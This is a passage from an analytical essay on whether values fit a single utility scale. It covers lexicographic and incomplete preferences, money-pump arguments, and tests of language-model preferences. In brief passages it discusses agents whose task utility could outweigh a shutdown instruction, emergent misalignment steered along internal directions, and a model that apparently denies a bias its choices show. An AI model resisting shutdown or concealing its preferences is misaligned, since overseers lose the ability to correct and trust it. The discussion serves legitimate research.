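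The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary. If u represents the preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does so in the same way. The utilities 1, 0.7 and 0 could be replaced by 100, 70 and 0, or by 30, 24 and 10, but not by 3, 2 and 1. The ratio between the gaps stays the same (tea is 3/7 as far above coffee as coffee is above water), as it does when converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The ratio between the utilities themselves can change, so it makes no sense to call one drink twice as good as another.

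The conditions don't limit how many basic values a person has, so a defender of single numbers doesn't have to accept monism. A critic who makes the representation claim about someone's preferences has to show that those preferences fail one of the conditions, most likely continuity or completeness.

### Putting one value strictly first

Suppose the designers of an AI assistant care about safety first and use helpfulness only to break ties, as a dictionary uses the second letter of a word only when the first letters match. Mathematicians call such preferences lexicographic. If an option has safety s and helpfulness h, then (s, h) ≻ (s′, h′) when s > s′, or when s = s′ and h > h′. These preferences are complete and transitive. But if both scores can take any value between 0 and 10, no real-valued utility function can represent them, even when every outcome is certain.

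To prove this, suppose that such a function u exists. At any safety level s, the option (s, 10) is better than (s, 0), so u(s, 10) is greater than u(s, 0), and the numbers between them form an interval. The intervals for different safety levels cannot overlap, because if s is greater than s′, even (s, 0) is better than (s′, 10), so the whole interval for s lies above the one for s′. Every interval contains a rational number (a fraction of two whole numbers), so each safety level can be given a rational number that no other level shares. But the rational numbers can be put in a list, and the safety levels, which are the real numbers between 0 and 10, can't. There are too few rational numbers for all the safety levels, so u cannot exist.

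In practice, safety may be scored in whole marks from 0 to 10 rather than on a continuous scale. The formula 11s + h then ranks every certain outcome correctly, because an extra mark for safety adds 11 and helpfulness can never add more than 10. The problem returns when outcomes are uncertain. Compare an answer that is sure to score (5, 5) for safety and helpfulness with a gamble that scores (5, 10) with probability p and (0, 10) otherwise. Designers who always put expected safety first will reject the gamble unless p is exactly 1, which violates continuity. Under the formula, the sure answer is worth 60 and the gamble's two results are worth 65 and 10, so the gamble has the higher expected value once p is above 10/11. If the 11 is replaced with a million, the gamble comes out ahead only when the risk of (0, 10) is below one in a million, but no finite weight brings that threshold to zero.

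*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proposes lexicographic utilities for the shutdown problem, which is how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise does its work well. If the agent adds a utility for its task to a utility for obeying, a valuable enough task can outweigh the instruction to stop. Under the proposal, obeying a shutdown instruction has strict priority over any amount of success at the task. The paper also suggests that a developer's instructions could have the same priority over a user's.

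Strict priority works badly when almost everything affects the first value. Nearly any useful action slightly changes the chance of some accident, so an assistant that put safety first and compared those chances exactly would hardly ever consider helpfulness. This is less of a problem when the first value is a yes-or-no condition that an agent can fully satisfy, such as obeying an instruction to shut down. But lexicographic preferences are not a very plausible account of ordinary human values. Parents who say that nothing matters more than their child's life still accept the small risk of driving the child to birthday parties. Continuity fails for some rules that designers may want to impose, but that is little reason to think it fails for most of what people care about.

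### A set of utility functions

Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves had doubts about completeness. They conceded that a person may not always be able to decide which of two alternatives they prefer, and thought that a theory without this condition would lead to "a many-dimensional vector concept of utility", which they found less satisfactory and did not develop. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, supplied the missing theory. They replace the single function with a set U of functions:

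X ≿ Y exactly when the expected utility of X is at least that of Y for every u in U.

When two functions in the set rank two lotteries in opposite orders, the person neither prefers one lottery to the other nor is indifferent between them. Dubra and colleagues proved that transitive preferences can be represented by such a set if they satisfy independence and a slightly stronger form of continuity. The proof restricts the range of possible prizes, but any finite list of prizes meets the restriction.

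In a simple example, a career in law scores (8, 2) for income and fulfilment, an improved law career scores (8.1, 2), and a career in music scores (2, 8). One function gives income 60% of the weight, and another gives it 40%.

| Career | Income counts 60% | Income counts 40% | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 5.6 | 4.4 | 10 |
| Improved law | 5.66 | 4.44 | 10.1 |
| Music | 4.4 | 5.6 | 10 |

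Both functions rate improved law above law, but they disagree about whether either legal career is better than music. This is the pattern in the small-improvement argument, which no single function can reproduce. Adding a third function that gives income a weight of 50% would change nothing, because it is a mixture of the other two and agrees with them whenever they agree. Dubra and colleagues proved that two sets of functions that represent the same preferences can differ only by such mixtures, by changes of unit or zero point, and by limits of these. When the set contains one function, this reduces to von Neumann and Morgenstern's uniqueness result.

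The mathematics doesn't settle the dispute about why people find such careers hard to rank, because Broome and Raz could both use the same table. Broome could regard each function as one way of making "a good career" precise, and Raz could regard the functions' conflicting rankings as a sign that neither career is better.

Robert Aumann had tried to keep a single function in 1962 by requiring it to represent less. An Aumann utility gives a higher number to the lottery the person prefers, and equal numbers if the person is indifferent, but a higher number does not always mean the person has a preference. For example, the last column of the table puts improved law 0.1 above both law and music, although the person prefers it only to law. Dubra and colleagues point out that one cannot recover the original preferences from such a function.

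The function is still useful for making decisions. Someone who always picks the lottery with the highest expected Aumann utility will never pick one when they prefer another on offer. They will get an acceptable option but won't learn that there were others. This gives substantial support to defenders of single numbers, because a single function can guide an acceptable choice even for a person whose preferences it misrepresents.

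The set of functions also handles Hare's two tickets, which seemed to favor a single scale. Every function that rates L+ above L and M+ above M gives the better-paid ticket a higher average, so a person whose functions all do this prefers that ticket, even though they cannot rank law against music. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* also defends preferring the better-paid ticket. It argues against the principle that a person need not disprefer a gamble that is guaranteed not to lead to an outcome they disprefer. That principle would have allowed the person to take the worse-paid ticket.

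### The money pump

Even if the mathematics doesn't need completeness, rationality might still require it. The usual argument for this is a money pump. Suppose someone owns a Fabergé egg (A) and has no preference between it and a long-lost wedding album (B), even if either comes with a dollar or two more or less. A trader offers them the album for the egg, and they accept, since they don't prefer the egg. The trader then offers to return the egg for the album and a dollar. They accept again, since they don't prefer the album to the egg minus a dollar (A−). They now have A− when they could have kept A. Someone exactly indifferent between the egg and the album would have preferred the album to A− and refused the last trade.

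But the person could also have refused either trade without acting against any preference. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, accepts that this makes the scheme a poor one for the trader, who may end up only swapping an album for an egg. A cautious person could block the scheme by declining the opening trade, since accepting might lead to A− and can't lead to anything better than A. Gustafsson therefore designed a sequence that exploits this caution. The person starts with the egg and knows in advance that they will receive up to four offers, which stop once they accept one.

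1. Pay one dollar and keep the egg.
2. Pay two dollars and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay one dollar.

Anyone who refuses all four offers keeps the egg and pays nothing. Gustafsson reasons backwards from the last offer. At the fourth offer, the person might accept or refuse, because they cannot compare the egg with the album minus a dollar. Refusing the third offer might therefore leave them with the album minus a dollar, which is worse than the album, and could not lead to anything they prefer to the album. So a cautious person would accept the third offer. The second offer is then a choice between the egg minus two dollars and the album, and they might choose either. Refusing the first offer might therefore leave them with the egg minus two dollars, and could not lead to anything they prefer to the egg minus one dollar. So they accept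 the first offer and pay a dollar for an egg they already own.

The argument assumes that a choice depends only on the options still available, not on what the person has already turned down. Thornley rejects this and proposes a policy of never choosing anything you like less than an option you have already turned down. Someone who follows this policy and refuses the album at the third offer will not take the album minus a dollar at the fourth. If they refuse to pay one dollar, they will not pay two. After refusing the first offer, they can then end up only with the egg or the album, neither of which is worse than the egg minus a dollar, so they no longer have a reason to pay out of caution.

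Gustafsson objects that an option someone has already turned down is a sunk cost. A person who sits through a bad film because the ticket was expensive makes this sort of mistake, and gives up a better evening. But someone who keeps the album because they once turned down the egg gives up nothing they would have preferred. Thornley proves that the policy never requires an agent to act against a preference if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards. This seems a good answer to the claim that incomplete preferences must leave a person worse off. Gustafsson can still say that, without the policy, the preferences don't rule out the sequence of trades that leaves the person worse off. The policy also requires the person to remember what they have refused. A single ranking doesn't, which is a practical advantage, but this doesn't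 show that everyone ought to have one.

Thornley mainly disputes the claim, common in writing on AI safety, that "coherence theorems" show that an agent will lose out unless it maximises expected utility. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not show this, since none of its conditions concerns exploitation. Money-pump arguments do concern exploitation, but they rely on further assumptions. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity also assume completeness, so the whole case is weaker if completeness is not established. For continuity, Gustafsson finds only something close to a money-pump argument.

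*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) turned the policy into a general rule for choosing between plans. The agent rules out any plan that is unacceptable given its preferences, then picks one of the remaining plans that was not strictly worse than another of them at an earlier point. Petersen proved that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or gives up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. For agents that simply make a new plan at every step, the proof under uncertainty also assumes that the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. The proof for agents that reason backwards doesn't need this assumption.

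Petersen argues that the rule doesn't create a complete ranking over time, even if the agent's behaviour suggests one. Someone who gave up the egg for the album and now refuses the egg minus a dollar behaves as if they preferred the album, and after many such choices they might look like any other utility maximiser. Petersen's example is a mule that cannot compare hay with water. Once it sets off towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone to the water. This argument applies less directly when new options appear that the agent had never considered. For such cases, at least when nothing is left to chance, Petersen proved that the number of mutually incomparable options permanently limits how far the agent's behaviour can fill the gaps in its preferences.

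### Preferences as a committee

An agent with several utility functions behaves somewhat like a committee whose members can each veto a change. Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, describes an agent that prefers both pepperoni and mushroom pizza to plain cheese but will not swap either for the other. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, and the agent changes its pizza only if neither objects. With a finite number of options, such a committee can represent any preferences that contain no cycles. The smallest number of members needed is called the order dimension of the preferences, which is two in this example. Wentworth thought that this might describe humans better than one utility function does, and that it certainly describes a financial market better, since the traders all have utility functions but the market as a whole does not.

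Four years later, Wentworth changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that the members of such a committee would do better to agree on a single ranking. In their example, John and David share a pizza and receive random offers to replace it with another.

| Utility for | Sausage | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
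| David | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni, but both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. So they sign a contract in which each gives up his veto with some probability, set so that they get anchovy as often as before, pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. If the contract moves ten percentage points of probability from mushroom to pepperoni, each gains 0.1 utility on average. When both have given up their vetoes, they have the complete ranking sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that committees have a reason to turn themselves into utility maximisers.

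Part of this gain comes from assuming the original committee is short-sighted. John and David judge each trade as if it were the last, though they look ahead when they sign the contract. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this mismatch and their assumption that both members expect the same offers. Petersen disputes their conclusion, arguing that an agent comparing whole plans could accept anchovy as a step towards pepperoni without adopting a complete ranking. If several plans are acceptable, the agent can pick any of them.

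A better argument for a single number is the mathematical result that, if an agent can randomise between its plans, any plan that no other plan beats for every member of the committee also maximises some weighted sum of the members' utilities. No weighted sum selects (4, 4) when (8, 2) and (2, 8) are also available, but a coin toss between those two has an average score of (5, 5), which beats (4, 4) on both values. An agent that cares only about expected scores therefore has no reason to regret missing (4, 4), but an agent that wants a balanced outcome does, because the toss always produces either (8, 2) or (2, 8).

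### Whether any behaviour maximises something

One defence of single numbers seems to make the four conditions unnecessary. Whatever an agent does, its behaviour maximises some utility function. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* discusses AI researcher Rohin Shah's version of this observation, with the example of a creature that just twitches. If a utility function assigns 1 to the complete history of the world in which the creature twitches exactly as it does, and 0 to every other history, then the twitching maximises utility.

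A utility function can be fitted to whatever a creature does, but one can also be fitted to a stone. Nobody can write down such a function until they know everything the creature will do, so it can't be used to predict the behaviour or as a target for training. By contrast, someone who knows that a chess program aims at checkmate can predict some of its moves in positions that nobody has seen before. A utility function based on checkmate helps explain the program's moves because it is far shorter than a list of them. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's reasoning as technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between the theorem's conditions and goal-directed behaviour.

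A function of whole histories also assigns numbers to the wrong things. Suppose someone sometimes chooses a musical career over an improved legal career, and sometimes chooses a legal career over an improved musical career. A function can assign the value 1 to every history that contains such a choice, including the history in which they chose music when improved law was available. But those numbers belong to choices from particular sets of options. There is still no number for music that ranks it correctly against the other careers, and the representation claim was only that no such number exists.

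Gustafsson has to restrict this sort of redescription for a different reason. A person facing a money pump might say that getting A− when they could have kept A is a different outcome from getting A− when they couldn't. If people may divide outcomes as finely as they like, every apparent violation of a condition disappears, and no behaviour counts as irrational. Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as different only when a rational person may care about the difference. With this restriction, the theory can be wrong about someone, but a defender who accepts it must also allow that the person's preferences may be incomplete.

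### Whether having to choose implies a ranking

A more practical defence is that people and machines have to act. Anyone who picks one option over another seems to have weighed the values involved, and might as well write the weights down. *The Specification Trap* uses similar reasoning against engineers who keep several objectives separate. A content moderation system, for example, has to balance freedom of expression, user safety, cultural sensitivity and factual accuracy. Whatever it does with a disputed post, it will favour some of these over others. The paper concludes that methods with several objectives "defer commensuration; they do not eliminate it".

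Many different weights can explain a single choice. Suppose somebody chooses A, which scores (8, 2), over C, which scores (2, 8). This fits any weight of at least one half on the first value. If they choose C the next day, that fits any weight of at most one half. A constant weight of exactly one half would explain both choices, but then any small improvement to one option should make them choose it. Suppose they sometimes still choose C when A has improved to (8.1, 2), and sometimes still choose A when C has improved to (2, 8.1). The choice of C requires a weight below about 0.496, and the choice of A requires one above about 0.504, so no single weight fits both. A defender could say that the weight changes between choices, but if it may change whenever the choice does, it explains no more than the function for the twitching creature.

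*The Specification Trap* accepts that a system could choose arbitrarily, but argues that it could then no longer claim to be aligned with human values. This doesn't follow from the paper's own premises. If Berlin is right and there is no correct way to weigh free expression against safety in some case, the system can still reject any option that is worse than another on every value, and an arbitrary choice among the rest doesn't miss a correct answer. Thornley makes a similar point about individuals. Someone who has to choose between two options may pick one at random, but this doesn't show that they are indifferent between them.

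Arbitrary choices can also be unfair. If a platform removes one person's post and leaves up another just like it, the first person has grounds to complain, even if either decision would have been acceptable alone. The platform can avoid this by adopting fixed weights and treating them as a rule it could reasonably have set differently. It can also publish them. *The Specification Trap* objects that training a model on principles such as "be helpful" and "be harmless" hides the weighting inside a neural network, where even its designers cannot see it. This seems to be a good reason to write the weights down in an explicit score, even for someone who thinks no set of weights is uniquely correct.

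Treating every forced choice as a preference can also cause trouble for an AI system that learns from people. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* considers a robot that learns what someone wants from their choices and decides whether to act on its own or let them decide. A person who must choose between options they cannot compare may pick at random and reverse their choice the next time. The paper proves that the person will then look less than fully rational to the robot. In this model, the robot always has reason to defer to a fully rational person, but it will stay under a less rational person's supervision only if it keeps track of its own uncertainty about what they want.

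Economists have begun to test for incomplete preferences in data where everyone had to choose something. Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, give each option an upper and a lower utility, which allows for people who cannot compare two options. They work out what can be inferred about these utilities from the overall pattern of choices, even without records of individual choices, and apply the method to the 2018 midterm elections in Ohio. They also show that researchers can use the overall pattern to rule out that everyone's preferences are complete if they have a suitable instrumental variable (roughly, an outside influence that lets them separate explanations that would otherwise fit the same data).

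## Whether measured values fit one number or a few dimensions

A language model can make thousands of choices in an afternoon, whereas election returns give researchers one choice per voter every few years, so researchers can test much more directly whether a model's answers fit a single scale. Some of these tests, and some studies of people, suggest that measured values are simpler than critics of single numbers would expect.

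### One utility scale for a language model

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, compiled 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time and asked each model which outcome it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as a reply. They presented each pair in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

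They then fitted utilities with a method named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². It treats every choice as if the language model drew a fresh utility for each option from a bell curve and picked the option with the higher draw. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For example, if x has an average of 2, y has an average of 1 and both have a variance of 0.5, the language model should choose x about 84% of the time.

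The fitted utilities predicted choices left out of the fitting, and the predictions were more accurate for more capable models. Cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, fell below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of triples. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

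A single scale also implies exchange rates between the things it measures. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve a·ln N + b to the utility of N lives in each country, then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as a given number in another. By this calculation, about ten American lives have the same utility for OpenAI's GPT-4o as one Japanese life.

The good fit is evidence against the claim that a single number can't represent values, at least for these models and outcomes, because one number ranks the outcomes almost correctly. It is much weaker evidence about how many values the models have, since someone with several values who always trades them off at the same rates would also make choices that fit one scale perfectly.

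### Forced choices and neutral answers

A model that may answer only "A" or "B" cannot report that it finds two outcomes incomparable. Mazeika and colleagues take the greater decisiveness of larger models as a sign that their preferences are complete, but a model may be decisive because the prompt requires an answer. So the forced choice may account for part of the good fit.

Forced choices can still reveal incomparability if some options are slightly improved versions of others. Suppose someone torn between law and music picks each half the time, even when one pays slightly more, but always picks the better-paid of two versions of the same career. Thurstone's method can fit part of this pattern by giving music a large variance, so that a small rise in the average for law hardly affects the choice between law and music. But the better-paid musical career can then reliably beat the original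 only if its average is much higher, which would make it beat law as well, so no choice of averages and variances fits the whole pattern.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparison of lives with GPT-4o and eleven countries, but averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates. They also found a hierarchy when they used a four-point scale that forced the model to favour one country. When they used a five-point scale that included "no preference", GPT-4o gave that answer for every pair, so all eleven countries got the same score.

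Their result seriously weakens the claim that GPT-4o values American lives less. It is less of a problem for the claim that one scale fits, since eleven equal scores also form a scale. "No preference" could mean that the model counts the lives as equal or that it can't compare them. Adding one life to one side would help to distinguish these. A model that counts the lives as equal should choose eleven American lives over ten Japanese ones, while a model that can't compare them may still answer "no preference". The model may also have learned that neutrality is the acceptable reply. Mazeika and colleagues say that it may deny favouring any country when asked directly, even though its choices show a pattern.

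Smaller format changes matter too. In a survey of opinions, Khan and colleagues found that reversing the order of the answers, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted a model's replies by more than the typical difference between countries in human data. *Mind the Gap* (2026) lets models answer "Equal" or "Depends" to moral dilemmas, but its rankings cover only the cases in which a model took a side, and it reports the frequency of the other answers separately.

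### Retests on newer models

Zhou and Ackerman (2026) replicated the good fit in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They fitted separate scales for seven models and four kinds of outcome (religions, animals, countries and policies). The scales predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average and never less than 88.9%.

The researchers then tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. They asked for essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations, and told each model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its work won a competition. Language models judging blind preferred the work done for a high-ranking outcome to the work done for a low-ranking one 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. Work done after a direct appeal for effort beat work done with the ordinary prompt in 76.8% of comparisons. The scale predicts how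 a model will answer similar questions, but there is little evidence that it measures something the model tries to bring about.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. When choosing between questions to answer, more capable models had fewer cycles in their preferences (a correlation of −0.67). The correlation was still −0.60 after the researchers removed models that strongly favoured options in a particular position. For tasks taken from people's jobs, removing such models left a correlation of only −0.25, which could easily be chance.

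Another retest found no such improvement with capability. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took 100 of the original outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They had models choose between each version and 30 other outcomes, 20 times per pair. A model that prefers the better versions should choose them at least as often as the worse ones against the same rival, but the choice rate held steady or rose with each better version in only 59.5% of the curves. The same models ordered the versions correctly 97.3% of the time when comparing them directly with each other. The middle-sized GPT-5.4 model did better than the largest, and letting the models reason before answering helped at every size.

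This test is strict, since one different answer out of twenty can make a whole curve fail. Curves that never change direction accounted for 93% of the variation in win rates on average, so many of the failures are probably small dips. One model passed the test only 10.1% of the time but had one of the highest shares of variation accounted for by such curves. One noisy scale is still a good approximation, although it is less exact than the low rate of cycles suggested.

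The inconsistencies may also have a pattern. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) propose that a model draws each answer from one of several internally consistent rankings. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should kill, their estimates of the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for one model to 4.9 for another. The estimate for human answers, pooled across many people, was 2.6.

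But Chawla and colleagues also estimated 4.9 rankings for a model that had to say which of two American cities had more people. Cities have only one correct order by population, so the extra rankings must reflect something other than competing values, perhaps different guesses or shortcuts. The same could be true of some of the rankings in the moral dilemmas. Their test against a single ranking also assumes that the noise has the same distribution for every option, whereas Mazeika and colleagues let the variance differ between outcomes. A model with unequal variances can fail that test without any cycles, though true cycles count against a single ranking under either assumption.

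A scale that ranks options well may still give unreliable amounts. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of what a person wanted and asked what that person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Suppose a model values one flight at $300 and another at $420, and the tickets cost $250 and $300. The first flight is worth $50 more than its price and the second $120 more, so the second could cost $70 more before the person became indifferent between them. When the researchers asked for this amount directly, the answers persistently disagreed with the separate valuations, and no single utility function in dollars could reproduce both. The models were estimating someone else's preferences, so the result concerns their use as advisers more than any values of their own.

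### Taboo trade-offs

People sometimes refuse the comparisons that these models had to make. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as infinitely important, so its members may not trade it for ordinary goods. One experiment compared political activists' reactions to routine trades, such as paying for a house or a gardener, with their reactions to taboo ones, such as buying body organs or babies. People responded to taboo trades with moral outrage and "moral cleansing", acts that reaffirm the threatened value.

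Tetlock and colleagues explain this with Raz's idea that some relationships depend on a refusal to compare. Their theory predicts that observers will be angrier the longer an official thinks about such a trade, even if the official turns it down.

People who are outraged by a comparison may still be able to make it. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that people who claim to give a value infinite weight may not choose accordingly. Tetlock's *Thinking the unthinkable* (2003) adds that people often go along with a taboo trade once someone describes it as routine or tragic. For example, people may be outraged when a hospital refuses an expensive operation to save money, but accept the same decision if the hospital explains that the money will save other patients. If people's answers depend on the description, an exchange rate measured under one description may not hold under another.

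Taboo trade-offs may also be easy to decide. In *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, Hanselmann and Tanner suggest that sacred values can simplify choices because people rule out the trade in advance. Their two experiments found, as predicted, that how difficult a decision was and how much negative emotion it caused followed different patterns. An easy refusal looks more like putting one value strictly first than like being unable to choose between law and music. Someone who puts one value strictly first does have a ranking, but no finite exchange rate can represent it.

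### Principal components of preference data

A reward model usually scores an answer in two stages. A neural network turns the answer into a long list of numbers, called features, and a final layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, examined the features for 550,000 pairs of answers, some judged by people and others by language models. For each pair, they subtracted the features of the rejected answer from those of the preferred one.

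Principal component analysis finds the direction along which such lists vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that covers most of the remaining variation, and so on. If the variances along three directions are 6, 3 and 1, the first direction explains 60% of the total. Luo and colleagues report how well each direction, used alone as a score, predicts preferences on tests, but not the percentage of variance it explains.

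With the smaller of the two reward models, the first component identified the preferred answer 73.5% of the time on a general test, about the same as an ordinary single score trained on the same data (73.3%). Most of the strong components among the first 100 came before the fortieth. On judgements of humour, the best component reached 96.4%, compared with 69.0% for the ordinary score.

The researchers then used five examples of each kind of judgement, such as humour or scientific rigour, to set weights on 50 components and their opposites. This raised accuracy on a test of these specialised judgements from 71.4% with the ordinary score to 90.0%. Random directions weighted the same way reached 84.8%, so most of the gain came from adapting the score to each kind of judgement rather than from the particular directions the analysis found.

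Each adapted score is still a single number. A reader who wants humour in a joke and rigour in a physics lesson may have one utility function that depends on context. The experiment supports using several dimensions to describe different purposes, but does not show that any one purpose needs more than one score.

Variance is also a poor guide to importance. If only one comparison in a thousand depends on whether an answer helps someone build a bomb, that difference adds little to the total variance, but it may matter more than all the others. A few components could therefore explain most of the variance and still miss a value that a designer must not ignore. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2024) cites earlier findings that differences in people's preferences often depend on a few hidden factors, and assumes this in its own model.

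### The bottleneck argument

A more theoretical argument holds that values can be learned from behaviour only if they have few dimensions. An evolved brain has limited capacity, and on this view it steers behaviour through a few signals. Many different considerations have to be compressed into these signals before they can affect a choice. The loss of detail would explain why people choose inconsistently, and the small number of signals would make their values easier to infer.

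The argument draws on a result about learning from demonstrations that Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng published in 2004. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features, and proved that a learner can come close to an expert's performance after m demonstrations if

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ)

Here ε is the allowed shortfall in the learner's performance, δ is the allowed chance of failure, and γ is the discount factor, which is close to 1 when rewards far in the future still count. With ε = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, the learner requires about 21 billion demonstrations for a thousand features and about 120 million for ten, so the bottleneck cuts the number by a factor of nearly 180.

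However, the formula gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, and a learner may succeed with far fewer, so it cannot show that values with a thousand dimensions are impossible to learn. Even 120 million demonstrations are far more than anyone could collect from one person. Much of the total comes from looking far ahead, since lowering γ to 0.9 cuts both figures by a factor of 100.

The assumption that the learner already knows the features matters even more. Luo and colleagues could adapt a score with five to fifteen examples when they used features from a trained network. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) reports that a reward model trained on one user's answers alone needs more than 500 comparisons to reach full performance. The tests differ, but the contrast suggests that much of the difficulty is in finding good features, which the formula leaves out.

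A bottleneck in the brain's reward signals does not guarantee simple values. A child born with a few basic drives can acquire elaborate tastes and principles over a lifetime, because experience supplies most of the detail. Simple values would be easier to learn, but that is not evidence that people have them. If the bottleneck exists, it is evidence that values are built from a small number of ingredients. In Abbeel and Ng's model, the reward is one number whether it is computed from ten features or a thousand.

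### One direction for misbehaviour

Some striking evidence for simple values comes from inside language models. A model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, may also give false medical advice or praise Hitler, which researchers call emergent misalignment. They have found that they can often control the whole pattern by shifting the model's internal activity along one or a few directions, each a list of numbers that they add or subtract.

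*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) estimates a direction from 50 pairs of answers. For each prompt, it averages the model's internal activity over a misaligned answer and over an aligned one, and takes the difference. The direction at a given layer is the average of these differences:

v = (1/50) Σ (h(misaligned) − h(aligned))

The paper warns that v may also pick up differences in content or style. The calculation would produce a single direction even if the 50 answers were bad in 50 unrelated ways, so finding v is no evidence that misbehaviour has one dimension. Changing the model's behaviour along v is better evidence, because it shows that different kinds of misbehaviour are linked in the model. But they could be linked and still be separate, like appliances that share a main switch. The model may also have directions for honesty, kindness or fairness that v does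 not capture.

Even if measured values fit a single dimension, goodness would not be simple. One number can give a model's position on an axis from bad to good, but what counts as good depends on how the rest of the network produces and uses that number. Similarly, a model may have a single direction for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it one number. The meaning lies in the weights that connect the direction to trunks, tusks, zoos and everything else the model has learned about elephants.

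Those weights put an upper limit on the description length. A model with eight billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up eight gigabytes. If it approximates goodness decently, then a decent approximation fits in eight gigabytes, along with everything else the model learned. This is a loose limit, equivalent to about four million pages of text, so it is compatible with Yudkowsky's view that no page of code could capture human values.

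The fitted utilities are short in the same limited sense. Mazeika and colleagues can summarise a model's preferences among 500 outcomes with 1,000 numbers, an average and a variance for each outcome, but those numbers don't include a score for a 501st. They also trained simple formulas to estimate utilities from a model's internal activity, and these worked better in larger models. Such a formula can score a new outcome, but only after the whole network has processed the description. Luo and colleagues' scores likewise need only a few thousand weights because a network with billions of parameters has already computed the features. Their experiments, like the fitted utilities and the taboo trade-offs, are therefore evidence about how many scales or ingredients a summary of values needs, but they don't show how much information it takes to specify what those scales measure.

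## Scalar reward in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning normally trains an agent on one number, even though its designers' values may need several scales. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the field, defended this practice with his reward hypothesis, which holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of a single number that an agent receives. Taha dates the hypothesis to 2004 in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*. For a chess player, the number might be 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

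Sutton later co-wrote *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh et al., 2021), which makes the bolder proposal that maximising reward is enough to produce most or all of the abilities that make up intelligence. The paper's example is an agent that gets one point for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, the agent might have to learn how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help, and eventually found a company.

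Either claim could be true without the other. Training on reward might produce intelligence even if some goals can't be expressed as a reward, and no amount of such training might teach an agent to talk even if every goal can be. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) connects the two claims through John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If McCarthy and Sutton are both right, solving reinforcement learning is enough to build AI.

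In the standard set-up, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions. The return is the sum of the rewards, with later ones discounted by γ:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Training searches for a policy with a high average return. The reward is usually Markov, meaning it depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Several well-known results against scalar reward depend on this restriction.

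### Whether intelligence needs several rewards

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept that a scalar reward could produce some abilities, such as learning and imitation, but deny that it accounts for all of them. They propose giving the agent a vector with a separate reward for each objective.

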